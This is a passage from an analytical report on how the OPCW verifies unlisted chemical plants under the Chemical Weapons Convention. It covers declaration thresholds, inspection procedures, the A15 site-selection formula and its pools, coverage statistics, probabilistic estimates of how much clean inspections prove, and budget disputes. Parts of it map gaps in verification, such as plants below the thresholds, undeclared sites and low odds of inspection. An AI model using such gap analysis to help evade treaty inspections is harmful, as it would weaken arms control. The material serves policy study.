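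The inspection may last up to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. It focuses on the plants that make DOCs, especially PSF plants. If the team finds something ambiguous and wants to see another part of the site, it must agree with the government how much access it will have. Under the British guide, companies should expect requests to see control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, laboratories, warehouses, first-aid rooms and the fire station, and should allow them subject to confidentiality. A government that wanted to keep inspectors to the declared plants would have better grounds under Part IX than the guide suggests.

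Some of the details that British companies should have ready show what inspectors look for, including the number of stainless steel, glass-lined or corrosion-resistant alloy reactors, vapour filters, gas detectors, high-security fencing and the medicines held by first-aiders. Making nerve agents involves corrosive materials and very toxic vapours, so a plant with all of these features deserves a closer look. But makers of ordinary toxic pesticides need much of the same equipment, and Part IX does not make having it a breach.

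A government may use "managed access", limiting what inspectors see to protect secrets while still letting them do their job. A company might cover equipment, log off its computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms or files at random instead of opening them all. The British guide advises firms to do this sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious. A company that restricts access must still show that it is complying with the treaty.

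Inspectors may look at records only where they and the government agree that it would help. In practice they usually need them, because they can't confirm last year's tonnage by looking at the equipment. The OPCW says its teams generally request documents including production records, batch log sheets and a complete list of the chemicals handled at the site. They use the list to check for Schedule 1 chemicals. In Britain, inspectors at an OCPF check the previous calendar year and the current year so far, while at a Schedule 2 site they go back three years. A British company that fails to keep adequate records can face prosecution. If a lack of records or access prevents the team from doing its work, it may report an "uncertainty", which suggests to other members that the state is not complying. The inspected government therefore has reason to agree to share records, although Part IX does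 not oblige it to.

The team may take and analyse samples on site only to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A sample may go to an outside laboratory only if an ambiguity remains and the government consents. The British guide describes sampling as occasional and mostly confined to Schedule 2 sites. Site staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch.

OCPFs normally have no facility agreement, which is a standing document between the OPCW and a government that settles in advance how inspections of a particular site will run. One is drawn up only if the government asks for it. This avoids a lot of negotiation over thousands of sites that may never be inspected, but the inspectors and their hosts have to settle questions of access during the 24-hour inspection.

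Afterwards the team has up to another 24 hours to write its preliminary findings. The British guide includes the form for an OCPF, which lists the declared figures beside the verified ones and has space to describe each plant's reactions, equipment and how it operates. An inspection therefore gives the OPCW the technical description that the declaration left out, but only for that site.

### Three invented sites

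The following three sites are invented to show how the thresholds work.

The first site makes additives for plastics. One plant produces 900 tonnes a year of triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant, and another produces 5,000 tonnes of a polymer from purchased monomers. The polymer does not count towards the site's declared output. Triphenyl phosphate contains phosphorus and is on no schedule, so it is a PSF chemical. The government must declare the site, and inspectors may visit it. The declaration would show one DOC plant that is also a PSF plant, total output under 1,000 tonnes, and PSF output between 200 and 1,000 tonnes. The activity code would probably be 516, "other organic chemicals", from which the OPCW would learn very little.

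Suppose the company then switches to dimethyl propylphosphonate, another phosphorus flame retardant used by foam makers, which is in Schedule 2. The company would have to report the chemical by name and forecast the next year's activity. Because the site makes more than ten tonnes, it would also be open to the longer Schedule 2 inspections. The second product contains a bond between phosphorus and carbon that is also found in sarin and VX, though a customer might see little difference between the two products.

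The second site is a small pesticide plant that makes 150 tonnes of malathion a year in batches. Malathion contains phosphorus and sulfur, and the plant's output is above the 30-tonne threshold, so the site must be declared under code 591. Inspectors may not visit because the output is below 200 tonnes. If the owner adds 60 tonnes of atrazine, a weedkiller that contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the total rises to 210 tonnes and inspectors may visit, although atrazine has nothing to do with nerve agents. If the owner instead stops making malathion and buys it in for bottling, the site no longer has to be declared.

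The third site is an oil refinery that turns several million tonnes of crude oil a year into fuels. All of its organic products are hydrocarbons, so it is exempt. Then it builds a unit to make 40,000 tonnes a year of MTBE, a petrol additive that contains oxygen and so is not a hydrocarbon. The exemption covers only whole sites, so the refinery loses it. Under the OPCW's handbook, the government must now also count the hydrocarbons the refinery makes by chemical reaction and the plants that make them. An American refinery would probably report just the MTBE plant, because the US rules exempt refinery products. Either way, the output is above 10,000 tonnes and inspectors may visit.

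The refinery's units are huge, run continuously and would be very hard to convert to making nerve agents. Yet inspecting it would use up one of the state's visits for the year, while inspectors could not visit the 150-tonne malathion plant.

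## How the OPCW chooses which unlisted plants to inspect

In 2015, 4,278 OCPFs were open to inspection, and the OPCW's budget paid for 169 inspections. Gülay, an official in the OPCW's Verification Division, gave diplomats these figures in *Data Analytics and the CWC* (2015). At that rate, inspecting every site once would take about 25 years, so it matters how the OPCW chooses them.

### Three weights, one of them unused

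Under paragraph 11 of Part IX, the Technical Secretariat must pick sites at random, weighting the draw by three factors: equitable geographical distribution of inspections, what the Secretariat knows about each site's characteristics and activities, and proposals by member states "on a basis to be agreed upon". The draw for Schedule 3 plants uses only the first two, according to a paper that the OPCW circulated for its 2008 review conference.

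Because the draw is random, a government that plans to cheat can't be sure that any of its inspectable plants will escape inspection. The weights make some plants more likely to be chosen than others, and they can conflict. For example, if most of the plants suited to making weapons are in a few industrial countries, a draw weighted only by information about the plants would send nearly all the inspectors there.

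The member states have never agreed on how to use their own proposals. Switzerland and the United States developed the most detailed scheme and explained it at a workshop in February 2004, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington. Each government would have had 100 points to distribute among plants however it liked. A plant's nomination score would have been the average of the points that all participating governments gave it. The Secretariat would also have had 100 points, but could have given no more than 5 to any plant and 15 to any country.

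Few governments could study some 4,000 sites, so the Americans suggested rules of thumb. A government might give all its points to PSF plants in the five countries on its borders, or it might copy the Secretariat's distribution.

Several governments could also agree to direct their points at one country. If 25 took part and five of them gave all their points to the same country's plants, that country would receive at least 20 of the 100 points in the average. If 100 took part, the same five governments would contribute only 5 points. The plan gave nominations their full weight only once 25 countries were submitting them, a threshold that looks low given these numbers.

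Italy objected that the Secretariat and other governments would be assigning points against individual countries, which could politicise the choice. Brazil wanted any method to respect the treaty's confidentiality rules. India asked why the plan drew a country first and then a plant. Nobody at the workshop argued that the existing method met the treaty's requirements, though this account comes from a government that wanted to replace it.

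Later proposals in 2005 and 2007 also included nominations and also failed to win agreement. Without an agreement, the OPCW has used two weights, and since 2007 it has described its method as an interim measure until the member states agree on a final one.

### From drawing states to drawing sites

OCPF inspections began in April 2000. At first the Secretariat drew a state and then a site within it. According to *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018), a state's chance of being drawn depended on its number of sites for the first two years, and from 2002 to 2007 every state with an inspectable site had the same chance. Within the state, the Secretariat favoured sites that scored high on A14, a formula it had devised in 2000 to estimate how relevant a plant was to the treaty's aims.

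Because every state had an equal chance of selection, a state with 4 sites could expect as many inspections as a state with 400, before any limits on visits applied. An average site in the smaller state was therefore 100 times as likely to be inspected.

In May 2007 the Director-General announced a new method, which applied from January 2008 and which OPCW documents call S/641 after the number of the note that set it out. It dropped the separate draw of states. The Secretariat now draws sites directly, with odds that depend partly on geography and partly on the score. For the geographical part, each state gets points according to the number *n* of inspectable sites it has in the pool:

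geographical points = 1 + ½√*n*

The square root makes a state's points grow much more slowly than its industry, and the 1 gives small states a minimum number of points. Each site then gets an equal share of the state's points.

| Inspectable sites in the pool | State's points | Points per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 11 | 0.0275 |

On geography alone, a site in a state with 4 sites is about 18 times as likely to be selected as a site in a state with 400 (0.5 divided by 0.0275), down from 100 times under the previous method. The larger state as a whole can expect five and a half times as many visits as the smaller one. The OPCW already used the same formula to choose Schedule 3 plants.

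Sengupta and Hassan tested the square-root rule against alternatives, using the numbers of sites that 77 states had declared by the end of 2006. They judged each rule by the expected number of countries in which it would uncover violations, so a second violation in the same country did not count. The OPCW's rule did better than both of the earlier ones and came within 2 per cent of the best possible result in every case they tried. Even the worst rule in their comparison came within 10 per cent of the best, so on this measure the choice of rule matters less than the long diplomatic argument about it suggests.

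Under their best rule, a state's odds of selection stop rising at 340 sites, because a state with that many already reaches the treaty's limit of 20 visits a year. They also assumed that a visit is equally likely to uncover a violation at any plant, which is generous because a government that wanted to cheat would presumably choose a plant that inspectors were unlikely to visit.

### The A15 score

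By 2010 the member states wanted inspectors to spend more time at relevant plants, but they did not want to declare anything more. Two ambassadors worked out a compromise, and the Director-General adopted it for inspections from January 2012. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (S/962, 2011) sets out the compromise, which kept the single draw and the square-root rule, revised the score and sorted the sites into pools.

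The revised score is called A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make DOCs, including PSF plants | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly output of DOCs | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | The site's main activity, by product code | 7 for codes 515, 541, 542 and 591; 3 for 514, 516, 522, 523, 525, 571–575, 579, 581–583, 598 and 599; 1 for 511–513, 524, 531–533, 551, 553, 554, 562, 592, 593 and 597 |
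| P | Whether the site has a PSF plant | 7 if it has at least one, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the previous ten years, otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

A pesticide site with three plants, one of which makes a PSF chemical, would score about 764 if it made 5,000 tonnes a year and had never been inspected. N^1.5 is 3^1.5, or about 5.2, M is 3, G is 7, P is 7 and A is 1, and the score is their product. A site with a single plant making 50,000 tonnes a year of one bulk alcohol would have a value of 1 for every factor, so it would score 1.

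A15 differs from A14 only in the values of G, which the Secretariat revised based on its own inspections. The highest value goes to pesticides (591), medicines (541 and 542) and a group of compounds that bond carbon to elements such as sulfur and phosphorus (515). Alcohols and fertilisers get the lowest. The OPCW reported that the new score matched inspectors' findings better, but gave no figures. The 2011 list has no value for code 519, under which Britain now puts methanol and urea, but any value the OPCW gave it is very likely to be 1.

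M rises with output and then falls back to 1 at 10,000 tonnes. The OPCW didn't explain this in S/962. The likely reason is that output on that scale usually comes from continuous plants. Sites that make between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes are more likely to have batch plants, but are still large enough to make a militarily useful amount.

But M depends on the output of the whole site, and a large site may consist of many small plants. If the pesticide site raised its output from 9,000 to 11,000 tonnes by running a few more batches in each of its three plants, its score would fall from 764 to 255, although its equipment would be no less suitable for making weapons.

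Doubling N, the number of plants, nearly triples the score. This makes some sense, since a site with many plants probably has varied equipment and a workforce used to different processes. But a site with 14 ordinary plants, none of them PSF and all in the lowest product group, scores 157, while a site with one plant making a phosphorus pesticide scores 147, if both have mid-range output.

N also depends on how governments count plants. If the hypothetical oil refinery's government follows the OPCW's handbook and counts ten plants, the refinery scores about 32 times as much as an identical American one that reports only the petrol-additive unit. With a G of 3, the first refinery would score 95. The small pesticide plant that made malathion and atrazine would score 49, even though it would be far easier to convert.

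P does not depend on how many PSF plants there are or how much they make, even though governments report both. The score is multiplied by 7 whether one plant out of ten is a PSF plant or all ten are.

Most of these defects come from the decision not to ask governments for more information. Every factor except A comes from the short declaration, which omits most technical details. Inspectors learn these details when they visit, but the formula does not use them. A team that found glass-lined reactors and elaborate vapour filters at a site could raise the site's score only indirectly, if the OPCW later revised G for every site with the same product code.

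Because the formula is public, a government can also work out the scores of its own plants. A government that reported one plant at the pesticide site instead of three would cut the score from 764 to 147. But a false declaration is a breach, and inspectors count the plants if they visit.

### The pools

Each year the Secretariat ranks each state's never-inspected OCPFs by A15 and divides them into thirds. The top third in each state goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. Pool D holds the sites already inspected. The Secretariat first sets aside a share of the year's inspections for pool D. Of the rest, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C.

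In 2015 the share for pool D was 20 per cent, so 34 of the 169 visits were repeats. Of the remaining 135, about 115 went to pool A, 13 or 14 to pool B and 7 to pool C. Pool A received about two-thirds of all visits.

The OPCW described the split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. If inspectors went only to pool A, a government could cheat at a low-scoring plant without being inspected. The deterrent in pool C is weak because 7 visits are spread over more than a thousand sites, but a government can't rule out a visit.

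The thirds are calculated separately for each country, so a site's pool depends on the scores of the other sites there. Suppose one country has three unvisited sites scoring 1, 3 and 9, and another has three scoring 150, 300 and 764. The site scoring 9 goes into pool A and the site scoring 150 goes into pool C. A single worldwide ranking would have avoided this, but it would have moved inspections towards countries with many high-scoring plants, and the OPCW intended the distribution between countries to stay essentially the same.

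Rounding also has the odd result that a state's only unvisited site always goes into pool B, whatever its score. Each pool gets a third of the state's total number of sites, rounded to the nearest whole number for pool A, up for pool B and down for pool C. With one site, that gives 0 for pool A, 1 for pool B and 0 for pool C. If that site were the three-plant pesticide works, it would have been in a pool with 13 or 14 visits in 2015 instead of one with about 115.

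Many countries are running out of unvisited sites. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), more than half of the 79 states with inspectable sites had no sites in pool A for the 2022 selection, while four states had between 50 and 350 each. Pool D is now the main way inspectors return to countries where they have already visited every plant.

The Director-General reviews the size of pool D every year. Pool D accounted for 5 per cent of visits from 2005 to 2011. Repeat visits made up 34 of the 169 visits planned for 2020, 27 of 162 for 2021 and 16 of 162 for 2022. A larger pool D spreads visits over more countries, but leaves fewer for the thousands of plants that have never been inspected.

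Some sites reach pool D without ever being inspected under Part IX. A company may make a Schedule 2 chemical in one building on a site and unlisted chemicals in another. If inspectors have already been to the site for the scheduled chemical, the Secretariat treats it as visited. This avoids sending a second team to the same company soon after the first, although the first team may not have looked closely at the plants making unlisted chemicals.

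### From a score to a site's chance

Within each pool, the Secretariat combines the score with geography. Each state has its geographical points and also a set of technical points:

technical points = 1 + ½√(sum of the A15 scores of the state's sites in the pool)

The Secretariat calculates each state's share of all the geographical points in the pool and its share of all the technical points. The average of the two shares is the state's chance of receiving any one visit. Each of the state's sites gets an equal share of the part of that chance that comes from geographical points, and a share of the technical part in proportion to its score.

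A made-up pool of two countries shows the effect. The small country has 4 sites, each scoring 25. The large one has 400 sites with a combined score of 40,000, including the pesticide site that scores 764.

| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical points | 2 | 11 |
| Technical points | 6 | 101 |
| Chance of receiving a given visit | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Chance for a site scoring 25 | 2.6% | 0.14% |
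| Chance for a site scoring 764 | (none) | 1.0% |

In the large country, the site scoring 764 is about 7 times as likely to receive the visit as one scoring 25, although its score is 30 times as high. The difference in likelihood is smaller because half of a site's chance doesn't depend on its score. This is probably part of the reason why the OPCW has reported that the score has little influence on which sites inspectors visit within a pool.

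The effect is stronger between countries. A site scoring 25 in the small country is about two and a half times as likely to receive the visit as the pesticide site in the large one. A real pool has dozens of countries, so the ratio would differ, but the site in the small country would usually still be more likely to be chosen, because both sets of points rise only with the square root of a country's total.

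This is defensible if the main purpose is to give every government some reason to expect inspectors. It is harder to defend if the purpose is to find the plants best suited to making weapons, since many of those are in countries with large chemical industries. The treaty calls for both and does not say how much each should count, so the OPCW weighted them equally.

### Running the draw

The Secretariat makes the selection in the autumn before the inspection year. According to Gülay, staff first check the declarations and run several trial draws, looking at how the results are distributed across pools and regions. They clear up doubtful entries and freeze the data, and then the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. For the 2022 inspections, the Secretariat used the declarations as they stood on 5 November 2021, and the latest full year they covered was 2020.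 A team that arrived in December 2022 could therefore be visiting a plant because of what the plant had made two years earlier.

When a state reaches its yearly limit on visits, any further inspections drawn for it go to other states in the order of the draw. In October 2011 the Executive Council adopted guidelines for all industry inspections, including those of scheduled plants. Under these guidelines, sites that have never been inspected should come first, no state with inspectable sites should go much more than about eight years between inspections, and at least 50 per cent of such states, preferably 60 per cent, should receive one each year. The draw does not guarantee these results, which depend on the pools, the square-root rule and how many repeat visits the Director-General allows.

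Some states complained that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon. Factor A in the formula was supposed to discourage this by cutting a site's score to a tenth if inspectors had been there the year before, but it reduces only the technical half of the site's chance of selection, not the geographical half. In 2019 the OPCW changed the method to make quick returns less likely, though still possible (OPCW, *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*, 2021). The average gap between visits to the same site then rose considerably. The change also brought more countries into the draw, with 46 in the plan for 2020 compared with 37 that had received OCPF inspections in 2019. The OPCW had expected this increase but doubted that it would last (OPCW, *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*, 2020).

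In March 2023 the OPCW was still choosing sites by the 2012 method with these changes. The method lacked the third weight and remained an interim measure.

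## What the OPCW's selection and inspections have achieved

People who call this method weak may mean that inspectors visit too few plants or the wrong ones, that the selection treats some countries unfairly, that the declarations behind it are unreliable, or that a visit would not uncover a violation anyway. Each criticism needs its own evidence, because a method can be fair to countries and still miss the plants that matter.

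### How many plants get a visit

At the end of 2024, governments had declared 4,617 OCPFs. Of these, 4,441 made enough to be open to inspection, and inspectors visited 137 during the year, or about 3 per cent, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). At that pace they would need 32 years to visit every site once, up from about 25 years in 2015, when there were fewer sites and more visits.

Suppose that every site has the same chance of a visit each year. The chance of being passed over in one year is then 1 − 137/4,441, or 0.969, and the chance of being passed over ten years running is

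0.969^10 = 0.73

About 73 per cent of sites would go a decade without an inspection. The real figure is probably a little lower, because the OPCW gives priority to sites it has never inspected. If inspectors never repeated a visit, they would reach 1,370 sites in ten years and leave 69 per cent unvisited.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per inspection |
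|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

Other chemical production facilities received more than two-thirds of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2024 and about half of the inspector-days, but there are a great many of them. Visiting them all within five years would take about 890 inspections and, at the 2024 average, some 7,400 inspector-days each year. The OPCW used 3,530 inspector-days in 2024 for all its work, including checks on old chemical weapons and special missions.

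More money would not solve the problem in the biggest chemical industries, because the treaty limits visits to 20 a year per state. For the 2022 selection, four states each had between 50 and 350 sites in each of the three pools that hold unvisited plants, so the largest of them may have had up to 1,050 plants that no inspector had seen.

### Whether inspectors go to the plants that matter

Low coverage would matter less if the visits went to the plants best suited to making weapons. The OPCW uses declared data to compute an A15 score for sites. In a 2023 report on the draw for 2022, it counted a score of 100 or more as high relevance. Sites with such scores made up 22 per cent of inspectable sites and received 40 per cent of the planned inspections, so they were about 2.4 times as likely as other sites to be on the plan.

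The selection does favour high-scoring sites, but inspectors don't reach most of them. If the same proportions held for the 137 visits in 2024, a high-scoring site had a 5.6 per cent chance of a visit that year, and any other site had a 2.4 per cent chance. At those rates, 56 per cent of high-scoring sites would go unvisited over ten years, compared with 79 per cent of the rest.

The 2022 figures describe a plan, not completed inspections. The OPCW had a budget for 110 OCPF inspections that year but assessed a list of 162, because it thought the shorter list would not accurately show how the method performs. The gap between plan and practice was wider in 2020, when the OPCW planned 169 OCPF inspections and carried out only 82 industry inspections of all kinds.

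Most of the targeting comes from sorting sites into pools. The median score was 55 in pool A, the top third of each country's unvisited sites, compared with 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, and about 70 per cent of visits went to pool A. Inside pool A, the score did very little:

| Pool A, 2022 selection | Score below 10 | Score from 10 to 100 | Score of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sites | 14% | 49% | 37% |
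| Share of planned visits | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Visits compared with an even draw | 1.8 times | 0.7 times | 1.1 times |

A low scorer in pool A was about one and a half times as likely to get a visit as a high scorer, and the pattern in the 2021 plan is much the same. The cause is probably geography. A site that scores below 10 gets into pool A only if most of its country's other unvisited sites score even lower. This happens mainly in countries with few plants, where the square-root rule gives each plant a much better chance of a visit. Sites with middling scores are less likely to be visited because too few of them are in such countries to benefit from geography, and their scores are too low for relevance to help much.

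The OPCW's own summary of these results contradicts itself. Paragraph 17 of the report says the method selected relatively more low-scoring sites and relatively fewer high-scoring ones, while paragraph 20 says it selects relatively fewer low-scoring sites and a higher proportion of medium- and high-scoring ones. The figures support paragraph 20 on high scorers across the whole list and paragraph 17 on low scorers in pool A. Paragraph 20 looks wrong about medium scorers in pool A, which had about half the sites and a third of the visits. A government that read only the conclusions would get too favourable a picture.

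All of these comparisons test whether the draw follows the score, but not whether the score identifies plants that could make weapons. A study comparing scores with what inspection teams saw at the plants would be more useful than further percentages.

### How the visits fall across countries

The OPCW's inspection plan for 2022 included 42 of the 79 states with inspectable industry sites, or 53 per cent. This met the Executive Council's minimum of half but fell six states short of its preferred 60 per cent. One of the 42 was due to be inspected only at sites that handle scheduled chemicals.

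| Regional group | Share of inspectable OCPFs | Share of planned 2022 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and others | 31% | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% |

The method has no rule for balancing regions, so this distribution is a side effect of how it treats individual states. An inspectable plant in Eastern Europe was about twice as likely as average to be on the plan, and one in Asia was somewhat less likely than average. A critic concerned with detection could object that a region with 59 per cent of the plants should get about 59 per cent of the visits, or more if its plants are more worrying. A small country could reply that it is already inspected far more often per plant than China or the United States.

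Part of Asia's shortfall comes from the yearly limit. The OPCW found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of inspectable sites in each state and the number the draw selected. The correlation fell to 0.89 for planned inspections, because the limit moved visits from the states with the largest industries to other states.

Chance also produces large differences between similar countries. In 2022, states with 105 to 160 sites were each due to receive from two to nine inspections. These differences should even out over a decade, but that may not reassure a government that receives nine inspections in one year.

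Unvisited plants are now spread very unevenly among states. Three-quarters of the states with inspectable sites had few or none left, and the OPCW expected another 15 to run out within a few years. After that, four or five states would hold nearly all of the unvisited plants. Under the yearly limit, those states could receive at most 80 to 100 visits a year in total. The OPCW made 137 OCPF visits in 2024, so at that rate the rest would have to go to plants it had already inspected. Some governments already complain about repeat visits, and they will have more reason to do so however the OPCW adjusts its formula.

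### What the declarations get wrong

The selection of sites for inspection depends on the accuracy of governments' declarations. In 2024, inspectors arrived at three plants that were not subject to inspection because their governments had made mistakes in the declarations. That was 2 per cent of the about 140 plants visited. If the same rate held for all 4,441 listed sites, roughly 95 would be listed by mistake, though three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

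These errors only waste a visit. The opposite error, in which a government fails to declare a plant, is more serious, and the draw cannot catch it because the plant never enters a pool. The three mistakes are therefore some evidence of how careful governments are, but they do not show how many plants are undeclared.

The OPCW can cross-check trade in scheduled chemicals because the exporting and importing states both report each shipment. In the declarations for 2023, the two reports disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, or 70 per cent. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical, such as different years or different ways of weighing a mixture, but they show how often honest governments disagree about tonnage. Only one government reports an OCPF's output, so nobody would notice a similar error unless inspectors happened to visit.

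Lateness is a smaller problem. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 21 of the 90 states with something to declare for 2024 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Most of them filed within a few months, in time for the autumn draw. Kuwait sent its list of OCPFs a year late, in March 2026. By then the OPCW should already have chosen the sites for 2026, so it would have had to use older data for Kuwait.

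### What inspectors found

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in its 200 industry inspections in 2024, 137 of which were at OCPFs. This means that no team reported being unable to confirm that a plant complied with the treaty. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the team recommended that the government provide more information in its declarations. Inspectors took and analysed samples in six. The OPCW did not publish these last three figures separately for OCPFs, so they also cover inspections at plants that handle scheduled chemicals.

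The 108 recommendations mean that the team wanted the paperwork improved in more than half of its visits. They are not accusations of making weapons. They are probably the inspections' most useful result in a normal year, because better declarations help the OPCW choose sites in every later draw, though the short form limits how much they can help.

Sampling would be the strongest test for hidden Schedule 1 chemicals, but inspectors rarely use it. They took samples in 11 industry inspections in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and six in 2024. According to British guidance, sampling is expected mostly at Schedule 2 sites, so inspectors at a typical OCPF base their conclusions on records, equipment and conversation.

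### How much a clean record proves

Inspectors may find nothing wrong in a year because nobody is cheating, because they didn't visit the right plant, or because they visited it and didn't recognise what they saw. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a record should change an observer's estimate of the chance that someone is cheating.

Suppose an observer puts the probability that a certain state is making chemical weapons at one of its inspectable OCPFs at *p*. Let *v* be the chance that inspectors visit that plant during the period, and *d* the chance that they detect the violation if they do. A cheating state then gets through the period with a clean record with probability 1 − *vd*. An honest state always has a clean record, if inspectors raise no false alarms. After a clean record, the observer's probability should be

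*p*(1 − *vd*) / (1 − *pvd*)

The table shows how an initial suspicion of 10 per cent, an arbitrary figure chosen for illustration, would change over ten years of clean inspections at the 2024 rate.

| Where the hidden plant is | Chance of a visit in ten years | Suspicion after ten clean years, if inspectors detect half of violations | Suspicion after ten clean years, if they detect every violation |
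|---|---|---|---|
| An average OCPF | 27% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| An OCPF with a score of 100 or more | 44% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| A Schedule 2 site | 87% | 5.9% | 1.4% |

For an average OCPF, ten years with no violation found lower the suspicion only slightly, from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Even if inspectors caught every violation at the plants they visited, it would fall only to 7.5 per cent, because the plant would probably not have been visited in that time. A clean record is much stronger evidence at Schedule 2 sites, because inspectors visit most of them within a decade.

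The true value of *d* is unknown. Five days' notice, short visits and rare sampling suggest that it is low, but reactors are hard to replace in that time, which suggests that it is higher. If inspectors would detect only one violation in ten, the suspicion would still be 9.8 per cent.

The same record is much stronger evidence against widespread cheating. If 5 per cent of all inspectable OCPFs, or about 220 plants, were secretly making weapons, and inspectors detected half of the violations at the plants they visited, the chance that 137 random visits would all find no violations would be about 3 per cent. The 2024 inspections alone therefore make cheating on that scale very unlikely. But few people feared that, and the treaty's members worry instead about one determined government, which may need only one plant.

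Such a government may not use a declared plant at all. Syria, the member whose concealment the OPCW has documented most fully, had to amend its original declaration 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research sites and work on six chemical agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised about the declaration. No method of choosing among declared civilian plants would have led inspectors to what Syria had left out.

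### The case for the present method

Defenders can accept this arithmetic and reply that it measures the wrong thing, because inspections are also meant to deter cheating. A government that used an average OCPF would face a 27 per cent chance of a visit over ten years. If it needed three plants, for example one for the agent and two for its precursors, the chance of a visit to at least one would be about 61 per cent. Exposure would be very damaging, so even a modest risk may be enough to make the government move the work elsewhere.

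The deterrent works mainly on governments that would otherwise use an ordinary declared plant. A more careful government could build a military site and not declare it, or use a small batch plant below the inspection threshold. Random selection makes the easiest route to a hidden programme less attractive, but detecting the others depends on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections. The risk is also lower in a country with 1,000 inspectable plants, where a given plant's chance of being inspected over ten years is about 18 per cent even if the state receives its full 20 visits a year.

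Equal treatment also has a practical purpose, because an OCPF inspection depends on the host's cooperation over access and records. A draw that sent nearly every team to four or five countries might find more, but those countries would have reason to resist. The current method has spread visits over more countries than the 32 that the OPCW expected when it adopted the method, and governments have accepted the visits for more than a decade without agreeing on a replacement method.

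The OPCW judged in 2023 that the method had met its modest goals of targeting inspections better without asking governments for more information. That judgment is fair, because plants with high scores do get more than their share of inspections and the declaration form has stayed short. But much of the weakness in targeting comes from the short form, which does not show which plants are flexible.

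### Critics, budgets and the number of inspections

Some governments that support the inspections have criticised the method. In its paper for the 2023 review conference, the United Kingdom objected to spending effort on methanol plants with a negligible weapons risk. In November 2026, the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* said that restoring the number of inspections "cannot be the extent of our ambition" and called for substantial reform of verification at the next review conference, in 2028. It did not propose a new way of choosing OCPFs.

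Member states discussed the selection method's performance in informal consultations in 2024, but it has received little attention at a higher level since. The agenda in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) had an item on late declarations but none on plant selection. Governments have argued more openly about how many inspections to pay for.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The total fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had risen to 200 by 2024. In November 2025 the member states approved a budget for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). They treated the 2027 funding as preliminary and planned to review it in 2026.

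India pressed for the higher number of 241 inspections, arguing in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* that this was a return to normal practice and should not count as an increase. It suggested using late contributions from 2024 if money ran short. In the March 2026 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's ambassador, Rampling, again supported restoring the 241 inspections. By November the Executive Council had unanimously backed a revised 2027 budget that kept them.

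A return to 241 inspections would make little difference to any single plant. If it also restored the 169 OCPF visits of 2015, the share of sites that go ten years without a visit would fall from 73 to 68 per cent, and a full round would take 26 years instead of 32. The extra visits would still be worthwhile because each one corrects a declaration and reminds a government that inspectors may come, but they are unlikely to change what a clean record proves.

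The 241 inspections depend on members paying their contributions. At the opening of the November 2026 conference, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that they had not paid about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, and that she had asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)). The United States owed much of it. According to the arms control specialist Greg Koblentz, cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its 17 million euro contribution by October. The OPCW had already used up its reserve of 8 million euros.

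Dallafior also warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January 2027 if the arrears were not paid very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). If industry inspections are among them, a given plant's chance of being inspected in 2027 will fall below 3 per cent, whatever formula the OPCW uses to select plants.

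## How export controls reach goods that are on no list

The CWC requires governments to report unlisted plants, while export controls reach unlisted goods through the exporter. Most exports need no licence, and governments publish control lists of the goods that do, such as certain machine tools, chemicals and chips. A catch-all control also requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or has good reason to know, that the buyer will put them to a prohibited use, or if the government has told the exporter that a licence is necessary.

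A company that makes ordinary steel pumps can sell one to a foreign dairy without a licence. If it learns that a buyer is building a nerve agent plant, it needs a licence to sell that buyer the same pump, and the government will refuse the licence. Customs officers could not distinguish the two sales by inspecting the pumps.

### Origins

Catch-all controls spread in the early 1990s, after Iraq had built weapons programmes partly with goods on no control list. German companies supplied much of the equipment for Iraq's chemical weapons plants near Samarra in the 1980s, ostensibly for making pesticides. Iraq's nuclear and missile engineers also bought foreign machine tools and components.

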